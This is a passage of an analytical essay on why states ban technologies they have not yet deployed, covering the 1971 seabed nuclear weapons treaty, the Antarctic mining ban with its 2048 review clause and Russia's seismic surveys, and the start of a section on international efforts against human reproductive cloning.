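A nuclear missile on the ocean floor appealed to military planners because an enemy would have trouble finding it. Satellites could photograph missile silos on land but not a container under hundreds of metres of water, so a seabed missile might survive a surprise attack and be used to retaliate. In the 1960s the American company General Dynamics worked on a design called Orca, according to RBC-Ukraine. Its launcher would have stayed anchored to the bottom until activated, then risen to the surface and fired. Fakti's *The secret Russian project Scythia* (2026) reports that American military analysts thought such systems would be durable, cheap and hard for an enemy to destroy. But they saw that it would be hard to send data to the missile, or check that it still worked, without giving away its position.

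Submarines already offered the same protection as missiles on the seabed, with fewer problems. Sea water blocks most radio signals, so a missile on the bottom would need a cable, a buoy or a sound signal to receive its orders, and an enemy might detect any of these. A submarine can come up and trail an aerial near the surface. It also keeps moving, while a missile fixed to the seabed stays where the enemy found it. Even at a quiet five knots, a submarine that an enemy has detected and lost could be anywhere in an area slightly larger than England and Wales a day later. Submarines can also return to port for repairs. By 1967 the United States had 41 missile submarines, each carrying 16 nuclear missiles.

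A nuclear mine was a simpler weapon that a state could leave near a port or naval base and set off later. American officials worried that a less advanced country might use a crude mine for blackmail in a local war.

### Whether the treaty ended any American plan

Smith's *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* went to Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, before the Geneva disarmament talks of March 1969. It enclosed a study in which officials from several departments listed the arguments for and against a ban. Among the arguments in favour, they wrote that the United States had "no present plans or programs" for nuclear weapons on the seabed, and that such weapons did not seem worth the cost.

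Supporters of a treaty had a reason to say this, so the fact that opponents did not contradict them is better evidence. Ware (1969), in *Memorandum From the Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense*, passed on the views of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who thought a treaty had a "potential for grave harm". They conceded that current programmes were not at issue, but worried that the United States might one day need seabed weapons to keep its nuclear forces secure. If the armed forces had already had a requirement for such a weapon, the Joint Chiefs would probably have mentioned it in these secret papers, and they did not. A few memoranda can't rule out a requirement recorded elsewhere, but Orca does not appear to have got beyond a study.

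The Joint Chiefs thought the United States would be good at putting nuclear weapons on the seabed. It led in marine engineering and had easy access to the deep Atlantic and Pacific, while Soviet access to the deep oceans was restricted and difficult. The Soviet Union also had more than twice as much land on which to deploy missiles. The Joint Chiefs concluded that a ban would clearly favour the Soviet Union.

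According to the argument from early timing, a state that knows it is ahead in a technology will refuse to ban it. The United States signed the treaty even though its officials had good reason to think it was ahead, which counts against the argument. The most likely explanation is that the United States did not want the technology.

Political pressure for other agreements played a part in the seabed ban. Smith and the other officials expected non-nuclear countries to demand progress at Geneva, above all on a ban on all nuclear tests, which the Joint Chiefs opposed. The study described the seabed as the topic most likely to produce early progress, and suggested that discussing it could reduce the pressure for agreement on harder subjects. On this reasoning, the seabed ban helped the United States avoid giving up things it valued much more, such as nuclear testing.

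### From Malta's proposal to a narrower ban

In August 1967, Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, proposed at the United Nations that the seabed be reserved for peaceful purposes and the benefit of mankind. According to the magazine Resources, Pardo was responding to growing commercial interest in the seabed as well as to fears about nuclear weapons. Governments then separated the two issues, assigning seabed minerals to a UN committee and weapons to the disarmament committee in Geneva.

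On 18 March 1969 Nixon told the American delegation to pursue a ban on weapons of mass destruction on the seabed, hoping to stop an arms race before it started. The same day the Soviet Union proposed a much broader draft, which prohibited every military use of the seabed beyond 12 miles from the coast. It also opened all installations there to inspection by any party that offered the same in return.

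The United States refused to demilitarize the seabed fully because it used listening devices on the ocean floor to track submarines. The Joint Chiefs believed that the United States had more military and commercial installations on the seabed than any other nation, and that the Soviet Union had little or nothing there. Full demilitarization would therefore have removed a working American defence system while hardly affecting the Soviet Union. The American draft of 22 May covered only weapons of mass destruction.

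The American government had argued over that draft for weeks. The Joint Chiefs wanted no treaty, but they also prepared the terms they considered least harmful in case Nixon overruled them.

| | Soviet draft | Joint Chiefs' fallback | US arms control agency | Final treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it bans | All military uses | Fixed nuclear and other mass-destruction weapons, and their fixed launchers | All nuclear weapons on the seabed, fixed or mobile | Nuclear and other mass-destruction weapons, with launchers, stores and test facilities built for them |
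| Coastal zone | 12 miles | 3 miles | 12 miles | 12 miles |
| Inspection | All installations, on a reciprocal basis | None | A formal right | Observation, then consultation, with inspection possible if doubts remain |

In *Memorandum From Spurgeon Keeny and Morton Halperin*, the two National Security Council staff members advised Kissinger that "none of these issues is of overriding importance". They expected to compromise on most of them, and predicted that the United States would agree to ban weapons that crawl along the seabed if the Soviet Union dropped its proposed ban on other military activities. Officials would probably have cared more about the wording if any of it had threatened a weapon they were building.

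In 1962 the Joint Chiefs had opposed a ban on orbital weapons partly because nobody could inspect satellites. In 1969 they opposed inspection itself, which Ware acknowledged was a reversal of a long-held position. They argued that a right to inspect would not help with the difficult part, which was finding a suspicious object, and that existing law already let states photograph or X-ray whatever they found. But they also feared that other countries would use an inspection clause to press the United States to reveal its own installations, so their support for inspection seems to have depended on which side had more to hide.

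The width of the coastal zone mattered mainly because of a separate dispute over territorial seas. The United States recognized only three miles. A 12-mile limit would put more than 100 straits inside territorial waters, so the United States was prepared to accept it only if other countries guaranteed passage through them. The Pentagon didn't want to concede 12 miles in an arms treaty before getting anything in return. The American draft therefore proposed three miles, but the final treaty uses 12 and adds an article stating that this does not affect any country's position on the law of the sea.

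The superpowers submitted a joint draft on 7 October 1969 and revised it three times. Coastal states wanted their rights protected, and smaller states doubted that they could verify compliance. The final text lets a state that suspects a violation ask another party for help or go through the United Nations. According to FAS, the General Assembly approved the treaty on 7 December 1970 by 104 votes to 2, with El Salvador and Peru against and Ecuador and France abstaining. El Salvador, Peru and Ecuador all claimed 200 miles of sea, so they were probably objecting to the 12-mile line more than to the ban.

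### How well anyone could check

American intelligence agencies were less sure than the negotiators that seabed launchers would be too big to hide. In a secret estimate of August 1968, which Smith's study summarized, they thought the United States could probably detect missiles under the open ocean before a substantial number were ready for use. But they thought a small number in enclosed seas would probably escape detection for some time, and that the chance of noticing a nuclear mine that needed no outside signals was minimal.

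Compliance with the treaty was therefore easiest to verify for large missile forces and hardest for the crude mines that officials thought a weaker country might use. The agencies expected a party that no longer wanted to be bound by the treaty to withdraw openly, probably after secret preparations. The treaty's short notice period makes that fairly easy. The State Department explained in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 75159 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* that it had borrowed the withdrawal clause from the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

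### Critics and defenders

The most common criticism, which the French scholar Georges Fischer made in 1977, was that the treaty amounted to banning a weapon system no one had ever put in place. Cabanel (1992) quoted Fischer in a report to the French Senate, *Projet de loi autorisant l'adhésion au Traité sur la non-prolifération*, and pointed out that the treaty did not cover submarines carrying nuclear weapons. American officials had expected the complaint. They thought India, Brazil and Sweden, whose delegation Alva Myrdal led, would keep demanding a complete test ban whatever was agreed about the seabed.

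Officials who favoured the treaty in 1969 argued that agreement would be easier before anyone had deployed a seabed weapon, and that such weapons would be hard to control and easy to misjudge. If one superpower had suspected the other of hiding missiles on the ocean floor, it might have overreacted to harmless activity. The treaty was also meant to discourage less advanced countries from trying to deploy seabed weapons.

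The first of these arguments fits what happened in the negotiations. The listening devices already existed and had defenders in the Pentagon, and the United States would not discuss giving them up. Seabed nuclear weapons had no such defenders, only officials who wanted to keep the option open. But the devices were also far more useful than the weapons, so the sceptics can explain the same outcome by usefulness rather than timing. The argument about less advanced countries is weaker, because a treaty can do little to restrain states that stay out of it. China joined only in 1991, and North Korea never has.

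### Why France stayed out

France did not take part in the Geneva negotiations. It later criticized the treaty for lacking a control system more independent of governments and considered it ineffective against the arms race, according to *Traité de désarmement sur le fond des mers et des océans (1971)* (2025), a study by the Académie de marine, a French learned society. France had suggested a seabed free of all military activity, so its objection was partly that the ban was too narrow.

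That may not be the whole explanation. France was building its own nuclear force and stayed out of the 1963 test ban and, until 1992, the Non-Proliferation Treaty. However, it had signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, so it did not reject every agreement the superpowers had shaped. It had no known plan for seabed weapons, and the treaty would not have restricted its future missile submarines. Like the Moon Agreement, the French case suggests that states do not always join a treaty even when they would give up little by joining.

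The Académie de marine still advises France against joining the 1971 treaty. It considers the treaty obsolete because the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea reserves the deep seabed for "exclusively" peaceful purposes. On that reading, the treaty adds something only on continental shelves, between 12 miles and 200 or 350 miles from the coast. The academy also fears that other countries would see French membership as a change in nuclear doctrine. Its legal argument is open to challenge, because a general commitment to peace is easier to dispute than an explicit ban on nuclear weapons. The American delegate told a UN committee in 1968 that "peaceful purposes" did not rule out military activities in general, and the United States has never joined the 1982 convention.

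### Review conferences and the missile called Skif

The parties reviewed the treaty in Geneva in 1977, 1983 and 1989, and each time concluded that it was working. Their conclusion is weak evidence of success, since no state is known to have wanted to put a nuclear weapon on the seabed in those years. The Académie de marine judges the conferences failures because they never produced a shared understanding of the treaty's terms. Article V commits the parties to negotiate further measures against an arms race on the seabed, but they have agreed on none.

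More serious pressure may now be coming from Russia. On 21 May 2026 the German broadcasters WDR and NDR reported that Russia has probably been working for years on ballistic missiles that it could leave on the seabed and launch by remote control. The missile is called Skif ("Scythian"). Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s secret “Skythen” project would station nuclear missiles on seabed* summarizes their findings, which draw on satellite images, Russian scientific databases and interviews with officers and experts. NATO reportedly believes that Skif is a modified Sineva, a missile Russian submarines already carry. Intelligence services have been watching the *Zvezdochka*, a Russian ship with cranes for heavy loads, and suspect that the submarine *Sarov* is also involved.

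Much of this remains unconfirmed. According to Fakti, NATO and the Russian defence ministry refused to give the journalists information, and Russia may not have got past the design phase. The clearest Russian statement came in 2017, when General Viktor Bondarev told a news agency that seabed-based Skif missiles were part of the country's arsenal. www1.ru (2025) quotes a military expert who describes a submarine dropping the missile to the seabed in a sealed container, and presents it as an answer to American missile defences. The name is also uncertain, because the Hertie School's *Security Tech Brief* applies "Skif" to a seabed-launched version of a different weapon, the Poseidon drone.

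If the missile exists, the treaty may still permit it, because the reports place it in Russian waters and the ban does not bind a coastal state within 12 miles of its own shore. This exemption matters much more for a missile that can fly several thousand kilometres than for a mine. In 1969, the American officials who favoured a treaty counted it as an advantage that the United States would keep thousands of square miles of coastal seabed where it could deploy such weapons. The Joint Chiefs worried that the Soviet Union would interpret the law of the sea to claim much larger areas, such as the Sea of Okhotsk.

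Helge Adrians, a German naval officer and researcher, thinks that Russia may want seabed missiles because they would give it a nuclear deterrent without the cost of submarines and their crews. If so, a weapon that the United States considered not worth the money in 1969 could be worth more to a country with a smaller budget. But Russia is still buying expensive submarines. Nilsen (2026) reports in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* that the *Khabarovsk*, which Russia built to carry Poseidon, was on trials in the White Sea in August 2026.

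### Underwater drones

Poseidon is a large nuclear-armed drone with its own reactor. On 29 October 2025, President Putin announced that a submarine had launched one and that it had run on its reactor for some time (Liang and Karamitsu, Arms Control Association). The public evidence for this programme is better than for Skif, though the account of the test is Putin's own.

The seabed treaty probably does not cover Poseidon in its ordinary form. American officials wanted the ban to apply only to weapons "whose principal mode of deployment or operation requires the use of the seabed", and Poseidon travels through the water above. Placing a version in a container on the ocean floor more than 12 miles from the coast would probably break the treaty, because the container would be a launcher. North Korea has a smaller nuclear-armed drone, the Haeil. The Maritime Executive expects North Korea to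 launch it from the shore, a floating platform or a modified ship. North Korea could also put one on the seabed without breaking the treaty, because it is not a party.

Putin has justified the Poseidon drone as a response to American missile defences, which suggests that Russia now sees more value in unusual underwater weapons than the superpowers did in 1971. Russia can deploy such weapons without leaving the treaty if it keeps its seabed missiles near its own coast and its drones off the seabed, so its continued membership is poor evidence that the ban is restraining it.

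## Antarctic mining: why a ban replaced a licensing system

In June 1988, after six years of talks, the states that manage Antarctica agreed on a system for licensing mines there. In October 1991 they banned mining instead. Between those dates, nobody had found a valuable deposit or shown that there were none. Antarctica is therefore an unusually good test of the sceptics' view, because the licensing agreement shows what governments had been prepared to do without a ban.

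### Why governments wrote rules for an industry that did not exist

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 does not mention minerals. Rothwell's *The Antarctic Treaty System* (1990), written while the dispute over mining was still open, suggests that this was partly because commercial mining then seemed so unlikely. In 1973 researchers on the ship *Glomar Challenger* drilled into the floor of the Ross Sea and found methane and ethane. Rothwell credits the discovery with convincing governments that mining might one day happen, although traces of gas do not prove that there is an oil field.

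Rising oil prices made the discovery seem more important. The price of oil roughly quadrupled after Arab producers cut supplies in October 1973, and more than doubled again after the Iranian revolution of 1979. Companies were also learning in Alaska how to produce oil in polar conditions.

The treaty parties' main worry was who owned the land. Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, France, New Zealand and Norway all claim parts of Antarctica, and the Argentine, British and Chilean claims overlap. The United States and the Soviet Union recognized none of the claims and reserved the right to make their own. The treaty froze this dispute without settling it, which worked well while people went to Antarctica only for research. But somebody has to license a mine, tax it and keep rivals away from the deposit, and the land's owner normally does these things. Two of the claimants, Britain and Argentina,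 fought a war over the Falkland Islands in 1982, the year formal talks on minerals began.

Countries outside the treaty also wanted a say. In 1982 the Malaysian prime minister, Mahathir bin Mohamad, told the UN General Assembly that Antarctica belonged to the international community and that the claimants should give it up. The treaty parties could expect such demands to grow if anyone found oil before the parties agreed on rules.

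In 1977 the parties agreed to a temporary moratorium on exploring for minerals or extracting them, to last until they adopted rules. The New Zealand diplomat Christopher Beeby then steered six years of talks through seven drafts. According to Rothwell, nobody seriously disputed during the talks that the parties needed rules before mining began. This fits the argument from early timing, except that acting early led governments to a licensing system rather than a ban.

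### How the licensing system would have worked

The result was the Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities (CRAMRA). It divided mining into prospecting, exploration and development, with stricter environmental standards at each successive stage.

A company would not have needed a permit to prospect, meaning to look for promising areas, for example with seismic surveys, but a state would have had to sponsor it and give notice. Before the company could drill for a particular deposit, a new international commission would have had to agree by consensus to open the area. A ten-member committee, including any state that claimed the area, would then have decided whether to approve the company's plans. Operators would have been liable for environmental damage even if they had not been careless, with exceptions for natural disasters, armed conflict and terrorism.

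Any member of the commission could have kept an area closed under the consensus rule. Some people therefore thought the convention would discourage mining. If they were right, replacing it with a ban changed less than it seemed to. Environmental groups worried that an organisation set up to license mines would eventually license one. Rothwell agrees with them that the convention rested on the assumption that mining would eventually take place.

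### What geologists had found by 1990

Geologists thought the Antarctic Peninsula was most likely to contain copper, lead, zinc, gold and silver. The Dufek intrusion, a huge body of once-molten rock, might hold platinum and chromium, but it lies far inland. A small, rich deposit of a metal such as gold near the coast would have the best prospects, because a company would have to ship all its equipment in and its product out. Almost all of these minerals were also plentiful in places easier to reach.

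Offshore oil would have been worth more, but it was also hard to extract. The weight of the ice has pushed Antarctica's continental shelf down, so much of it lies under several hundred metres of water, and icebergs can scrape the seabed where a company would install its wellheads. The American geophysicist John Behrendt published eight papers between 1981 and 1991, all concluding that Antarctica had no known petroleum or mineral resources. The price of oil also fell by about half in 1986, two years before governments adopted CRAMRA.

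The expected value of Antarctic minerals was low both when governments agreed to license mining and when they later banned it. The low value may explain why a ban was possible, but it can't explain why governments replaced licensing with a ban.

### The oil spills and Australia's refusal

CRAMRA opened for signature on 25 November 1988. Nine states signed that day, including the Soviet Union, and the United States signed five days later. But Australian ministers were already arguing over whether to sign. The treasurer, Paul Keating, was opposed, and his department objected because of revenue and subsidies, not wildlife. The environment minister, Graham Richardson, was against mining but accepted official advice to support the convention.

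On 28 January 1989 the Argentine supply ship *Bahía Paraíso* ran aground near an American research station on the Antarctic Peninsula and spilled about 600,000 litres of fuel. On 24 March the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Alaska and spilled about 40 million litres of crude oil. Neither ship was involved in mining, but the spills showed how much damage oil could do in polar waters just as governments were deciding whether to sign the agreement to license mining in Antarctica.

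In April the French prime minister, Michel Rocard, expressed doubts about the convention. In early May the Australian opposition called for a ban on mining, and the Australian Senate gave notice that it opposed the convention. On 13 May Green candidates won the balance of power in Tasmania's state election. On 22 May the Australian prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that Australia would not sign and would seek a ban.

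Australia had unusual power to stop the convention, known as CRAMRA. It could not enter into force until the states needed to fill its committees for every part of Antarctica had joined, and each area's committee had to include any state claiming that area. Some lawyers argued that the convention could still take effect without Australia, but that would have been legally doubtful. Securing a ban was much harder, because Australia had to persuade every other Consultative Party.

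Most governments were angry at first. Britain continued with a bill to license mining under the convention, and signatories rose from 14 in mid-1989 to 19 when the signing period ended that November. Hawke toured several capitals in June, but only the French government gave full support. The ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau was campaigning against the convention in France, where more than a million people signed his petition. On 18 August Hawke and Rocard announced a joint initiative to protect the Antarctic environment.

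When the Consultative Parties met in Paris that October, they kept both options open. They agreed to hold one special meeting on environmental protection and another on liability rules under CRAMRA. The French and Australian proposal did not explicitly ban mining, and said only that states should prohibit harmful activities "where agreed as necessary". In February 1990 New Zealand, which had led the drafting of CRAMRA, put off ratifying it.

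### Viña del Mar, Madrid and the American demand

The talks on environmental protection opened in Viña del Mar, Chile, in November 1990. Delegates did not settle the question of minerals, but a draft by the Norwegian diplomat Rolf Trolle Andersen became the basis for the next session. That November, President George H. W. Bush also signed a law that barred Americans from mining in Antarctica while governments negotiated a new agreement.

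The delegates met again in Madrid in April 1991 and agreed on a draft that banned mining. In a statement on 30 April, Hawke (1991) said Belgium and Italy had joined the initiative, followed by Germany and Japan shortly before the meeting. Under the draft, any Consultative Party could call a review conference after fifty years, but the ban could change only if all the current Consultative Parties agreed. Hawke pointed out this gave each of them a veto on mining.

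In June the United States refused to accept these terms without a way out. The chief American delegate, Curtis Bohlen, thought future generations should have the right to decide, according to *Antarctica’s mining ban may face meltdown, but let’s pretend everything’s chill* in the South African news site Daily Maverick. A US House committee explained in 1992 that the United States had been willing to accept an indefinite ban but "refused to accept a permanent ban" in case it needed the minerals one day. On 3 July Bush announced that the United States would sign an amended text. Governments adopted it on 4 October 1991, and all the Consultative Parties signed within a year.

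### Article 25 and the year 2048

Despite the common belief that the ban expires in 2048, nothing happens automatically that year. As the Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* (2016) explains, even a review takes place only if a state asks for one. Article 25 of the Protocol, part of which appears in the Biodiversity Center of Japan's *The Antarctic Treaty*, sets out how states could lift the ban:

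1. They can amend the Protocol at any time if all the Consultative Parties agree.
2. From 14 January 2048, fifty years after the Protocol entered into force, any Consultative Party can request a review conference.
3. The conference can adopt an amendment by a majority of the parties, which must include three-quarters of the 26 states that were Consultative Parties in 1991. At least 20 of the 26 would have to vote for it.
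4. The amendment takes effect only when three-quarters of the current Consultative Parties have ratified it, including all 26 of the original ones.
5. The ban stays in place until there is a binding system for deciding whether mining is acceptable and on what conditions. That system must protect the position of states with territorial claims and of states that reject the claims.
6. If an amendment has not taken effect three years after the parties receive notice of it, any party can announce that it is leaving the Protocol. It is free to go two years later.

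The treaty text refers to a majority of "the Parties" at the conference, while the Australian Antarctic Program describes it as a majority of Consultative Parties. The difference could affect the count, but under either reading each of the 26 original states can stop an amendment from taking effect.

The United States therefore left the veto in place but made it less useful. Suppose 25 of the original states ratify a mining system and Australia refuses. The ban stays in the Protocol, but after three years the others can begin to leave, and once out, they could mine without following any of the Protocol's environmental rules. Australia might prefer a licensing system it disliked to that outcome.

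The American addition lets a state abandon the ban only after a conference has adopted an amendment. Walters, in *US Senate chair*, describes the addition as a walk-out clause that states can use from 2048. Seven of the 26 states that were Consultative Parties in 1991 can prevent an amendment from being adopted. The seven states with territorial claims were all among the 26, so together they could block both an amendment and the exit it would open.

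Even if a conference adopted an amendment in 2048, no state could use this exit before about 2053. At an annual discount rate of 5 per cent, a payoff that far ahead was worth, in 1991, about a twentieth of its face value. The United States nevertheless delayed the treaty to keep the option. It may have cared more about the principle than the minerals, or officials may not have discounted the distant future as economists do.

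### Why governments changed their minds

The low value of the minerals made the ban easier to accept. No company had a mine to defend, and the Australian mining industry's council lobbied for CRAMRA without success. The American demand shows that at least one government still saw some value in being able to mine one day, but the United States was willing to wait more than half a century.

Australia's refusal also made a ban easier for other governments to accept, because by 1991 they could no longer count on the licensing system. Without a ban, they would have had only the 1977 moratorium, which they had always meant to replace. A lasting dispute over minerals could also have threatened the Antarctic Treaty, which they valued far more than mining, because from 1991 any Consultative Party could call a conference to review it. A government that preferred CRAMRA to a ban might still have preferred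 a ban to keeping the moratorium and putting the treaty at risk.

Environmental campaigners had wanted a ban long before Australia did. In 1972 a conference on national parks called for Antarctica to become a "world park" under the United Nations. New Zealand took up the idea in 1975, but only Chile supported it. Greenpeace and the Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition, an alliance of environmental groups, revived it in the 1980s. Greenpeace also set up its own base in Antarctica.

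Campaigners had made mining unpopular, and the oil spills helped them succeed in 1989, but they also needed a proposal that claimant states could accept. New Zealand's earlier plan would have put Antarctica under international administration. The Australian and French plan kept it under the existing treaty and left the territorial claims alone, so governments could agree to protect the environment without giving up their claims or their control.

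Domestic politics probably explains why Australia moved first. Its main parties were competing for environmentalist votes, and Hawke would have risked losing support by signing a convention that the opposition had rejected. Rothwell reports that some governments suspected Australia and France of acting mainly because of the growing power of Green parties. Both governments may well have had electoral motives. That fits the view that political pressure produced the ban, because influencing voters is one of the main ways campaigners put pressure on a government.

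Australia also had interests as a claimant to about 42 per cent of Antarctica, the largest claim of any country. Under CRAMRA, it would have had to share control of mining there. The Treasury's objections suggest that some officials cared about the money. A ban would stop others from profiting from minerals in territory that Australia regarded as its own, and would prevent Antarctic mines from competing with Australia's large mining industry. But other claimants had similar reasons to resist shared control, and two of them, Britain and New Zealand, initially defended CRAMRA. Australia's status as a claimant gave it the power to stop the convention, but does not explain why it used that power in May 1989, after negotiating for six years.

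The Antarctic ban is therefore better evidence that political pressure can produce a ban than the treaties on nuclear weapons in orbit and on the seabed. American officials had no plans to put nuclear weapons in either place, and the treaties confirmed that policy. In Antarctica, governments had written detailed rules for mining and begun to sign them, but they agreed to a ban instead after public opposition grew. They still gave up little, since they were only keeping open the option to mine, and the same pressure might not have overcome an industry that was already making money.

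The ban's effect since then is harder to judge. If CRAMRA had entered into force, companies might still have found Antarctic mining too expensive, and any one member of the commission could have kept areas closed. The clearest practical difference so far is that the Protocol forbids prospecting, which CRAMRA would have allowed.

### The Russian surveys

The *Akademik Alexander Karpinsky* is a survey ship that belongs to a subsidiary of Rosgeo, Russia's state mineral exploration company. It fires bursts of compressed air into the sea and records the echoes from layers of rock under the seabed. The echoes show how thick the sediments are and whether they form shapes that could trap oil or gas. Scientists use the same kind of data to study how continents broke apart and how the Antarctic ice sheet grew.

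The Protocol exempts scientific research from the ban but does not define the term, as the Wilson Center's *Antarctic Diplomacy in a BRICS+ World* points out. Whether the surveys are legal therefore depends largely on their purpose. Alan Hemmings, an expert on Antarctic governance who observed the Madrid negotiations, told Walters that Russia is prospecting, and so violating the Protocol. He takes his definition of prospecting from CRAMRA, where it included identifying areas "for possible exploration and development". If that convention had entered into force, Russia could have carried out such surveys openly after giving notice.

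The best evidence about the purpose of the Russian surveys comes from the surveyors. Daily Maverick (2026) found that, according to records of a 2019 meeting at Rosgeo's subsidiary, that season's expedition aimed to assess Antarctica's "mineral resource potential". The subsidiary's expedition reports from 2018 onwards refer nearly 20 times to the potential for oil, gas or other raw materials along the coast that no state claims. Pavel Lunev, who used to run the subsidiary and now heads the Russian Antarctic Expedition, told the news site that the surveys were ordinary science.

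Russia has also assured other governments, including in May 2024, that it is not prospecting. An earlier assurance was less firm. According to Daily Maverick (2025), a Russian draft paper for the parties' 2002 meeting in Warsaw argued that the work was scientific, but did not rule out using Antarctic minerals "in the indefinitely remote future". A state that expected the ban to last forever would have less reason to look for oil, although it might still want the data for science. The subsidiary also reports that the surveys increase Russia's presence in the region, which Russia may value even if it never drills.

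### The figure of 511 billion barrels

In May 2024 newspapers reported that Russia had discovered 511 billion barrels of oil in waters that Britain claims. That would be nearly twice Saudi Arabia's proven reserves. The Wilson Center, which gives the figure as 510 billion, traces it to a 2020 Rosgeo document about oil and gas prospects on the Antarctic shelf.

Rosgeo had announced a potential 70 billion tonnes of oil and gas. A tonne of crude oil is about 7.3 barrels, and 70 billion times 7.3 is exactly 511 billion, so that figure probably comes from this conversion and is less precise than it looks. The conversion also treats gas as oil. Rosgeo's estimate was for waters off East Antarctica. The British claim is on the other side of the continent, although the *Karpinsky* has worked there too.

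Rosgeo was estimating what the rocks might contain and had not discovered an oil field. Seismic surveys can find places where oil might have collected, but only drilling can show whether it is there. Rosgeo also did not say how much oil was recoverable (Daily Maverick, 2025). The estimate is therefore poor evidence that Antarctic oil has become worth extracting, though it suggests that Rosgeo wants people to think the region is valuable.

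### Reaffirmations and the Hiroshima meeting

The treaty parties have repeatedly promised to keep the ban. In 2016 they adopted a resolution that reaffirmed it and tried to correct the mistaken belief that it expires in 2048. In 2019, according to SBS News' *Australia re-commits to keeping Antarctic free of mining, military*, 54 countries backed a declaration in Prague that included a commitment not to mine. The Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's *Final Report* (2023) lists another resolution reaffirming the ban, which the United States led and Russia supported.

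Governments give up little by making these promises while nobody is ready to mine. Walters argues that the 2023 resolution even helped Russia, which could point to its support for the ban while continuing its surveys. Reaffirmations may make it more embarrassing for a government to seek a licensing system for mining later, but they don't settle what counts as prospecting and what counts as research.

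Some governments have responded more forcefully outside the meetings. In February 2024 the United States imposed sanctions on the *Karpinsky*. Britain published an Antarctic strategy in December 2025 that described prospecting as illegal. In February 2026 Jim Risch, the chair of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, accused Russia of breaking the Antarctic Treaty by exploring for resources. Hemmings thinks Risch named the wrong agreement, because the ban is in the Protocol, and the wrong activity, because exploration would involve drilling.

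The Consultative Parties met in Hiroshima from 11 to 21 May 2026. The *Host Country Communiqué* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026) covers emperor penguins, tourism and climate change but does not mention minerals. It reports a resolution urging governments to share more information about their activities. It also reports that the United States inspected several countries' stations in January, including Russian ones, though inspecting stations on land would reveal little about a survey ship at sea.

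Daily Maverick reports that Russia itself gave the meeting new information about the surveys, in a paper describing seismic work by the *Karpinsky* during the 2024–25 season in the Bellingshausen Sea and between the Amundsen and Ross seas. No other state submitted a paper about the surveys. Other governments may have wanted to avoid confronting Russia because the body needs its agreement to make decisions.

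The Russian paper contradicts the ship's tracking signals, which placed it in the Baltic region that season. The Estonian navy also said in December 2025 that the ship had not left Russian waters since May 2024. Daily Maverick infers that the ship faked its position to hide prospecting. An Estonian official confirmed a false signal in September 2024, but a ship under sanctions could have other reasons to hide. Sanctions are a less convincing explanation, though, because Daily Maverick also describes a misleading signal from February 2023, a year before the American sanctions.

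### The separate dispute over krill and marine reserves

News reports about failed Antarctic protection talks usually concern fishing, not mining. A different body, the Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR), regulates fishing under a 1980 convention. *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute* (Heilprin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 its members left Hobart, Australia, without agreeing on new marine reserves or revised fishing rules, for the tenth year in a row. The proposals included a reserve off the western Antarctic Peninsula, according to *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica* (Heath, 2026).

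Both bodies decide by consensus, so a single state can block a marine reserve and leave the area open to fishing, but it can also block a change to the Protocol and keep the mining ban in place. The failure in Hobart therefore does not mean the ban is about to collapse.

Russia may nevertheless see a connection between marine reserves and oil. It has blocked proposed reserves in areas that overlap with the *Karpinsky*'s surveys. Before the commission's October 2025 meeting, Russian authorities in Crimea arrested Leonid Pshenichnov, a marine biologist in the Ukrainian delegation. Walters saw what was said to be a translated charge sheet, which accused Pshenichnov of supporting reserves that would prevent Russia from exploiting oil and gas on the Antarctic shelf. The head of the Ukrainian delegation confirmed that the original charges mentioned Russia's oil and gas interests, but said the authorities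 had since replaced them with charges about limits on krill fishing.

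## Human reproductive cloning: wide agreement without a world treaty

During four years of UN talks on cloning, governments agreed that nobody should make a cloned child. They still failed to write a treaty against it, because making a cloned child begins with the same steps as a procedure that might produce cells for treating disease.

### One technique with two uses

The procedure is called nuclear transfer. In humans it would begin like this:

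1. Scientists take an unfertilised egg from a donor and remove its chromosomes.
2. They fuse the egg with a body cell, such as a skin cell, from the person they want to copy. The egg then has that person's full set of 46 chromosomes. An ordinary egg contributes 23, and sperm supplies the rest.
3. They use an electrical pulse or a chemical to make the egg divide, as fertilisation normally would.
4. They grow the embryo for five or six days, until it is a hollow ball of cells called a blastocyst.

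To produce a child, a doctor would then place the blastocyst in a woman's womb. For research, scientists instead take it apart and grow its inner cells in a dish. These stem cells can turn into any tissue in the body and would match the patient who supplied the original cell. An inspector who visited the laboratory before either step could not tell which one the scientists were planning.

A clone is not a perfect copy, because the egg contributes a little DNA from outside its nucleus. The Council of Europe's protocol allows for this by defining "genetically identical" as having the same set of nuclear genes.

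Most cloning attempts fail. A skin cell uses only some of its genes, and the egg has to reset them within hours so that they can build a whole body. In the Dolly experiment, only 29 of 277 eggs became embryos fit to transfer, and one lamb was born. A woman who takes hormones to donate eggs typically supplies 10 to 20, so a similar success rate in humans would require 14 to 28 donors for each child. Cloned animals that reach birth are also unusually likely to be oversized or to have defective organs.

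The few people who defended reproductive cloning appealed to reproductive freedom or hoped it would help infertile couples. Langlois (2017), in *The global governance of human cloning*, reports that opponents feared psychological harm to the child. Parents might expect a clone to repeat the life of the person they had copied, and the clone might feel trapped by knowing how that life had gone. Identical twins share their genes without obvious harm, but they grow up at the same time. People on both sides mostly agreed that it would be wrong to try cloning a human with existing methods, because they often failed in animals and would endanger mother and child. A government that banned reproductive cloning therefore gave up something unsafe that few of its citizens wanted and most probably found repugnant.

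### Declarations, a protocol and national laws

Dolly's birth was announced in February 1997, and international bodies acted within months. The World Health Organization passed resolutions against human cloning in 1997 and 1998. UNESCO's declaration of November 1997 gives reproductive cloning as an example of a practice "contrary to human dignity". The European Union prohibited reproductive cloning in its 2000 Charter of Fundamental Rights, but the charter applies to member states only when they carry out EU law.

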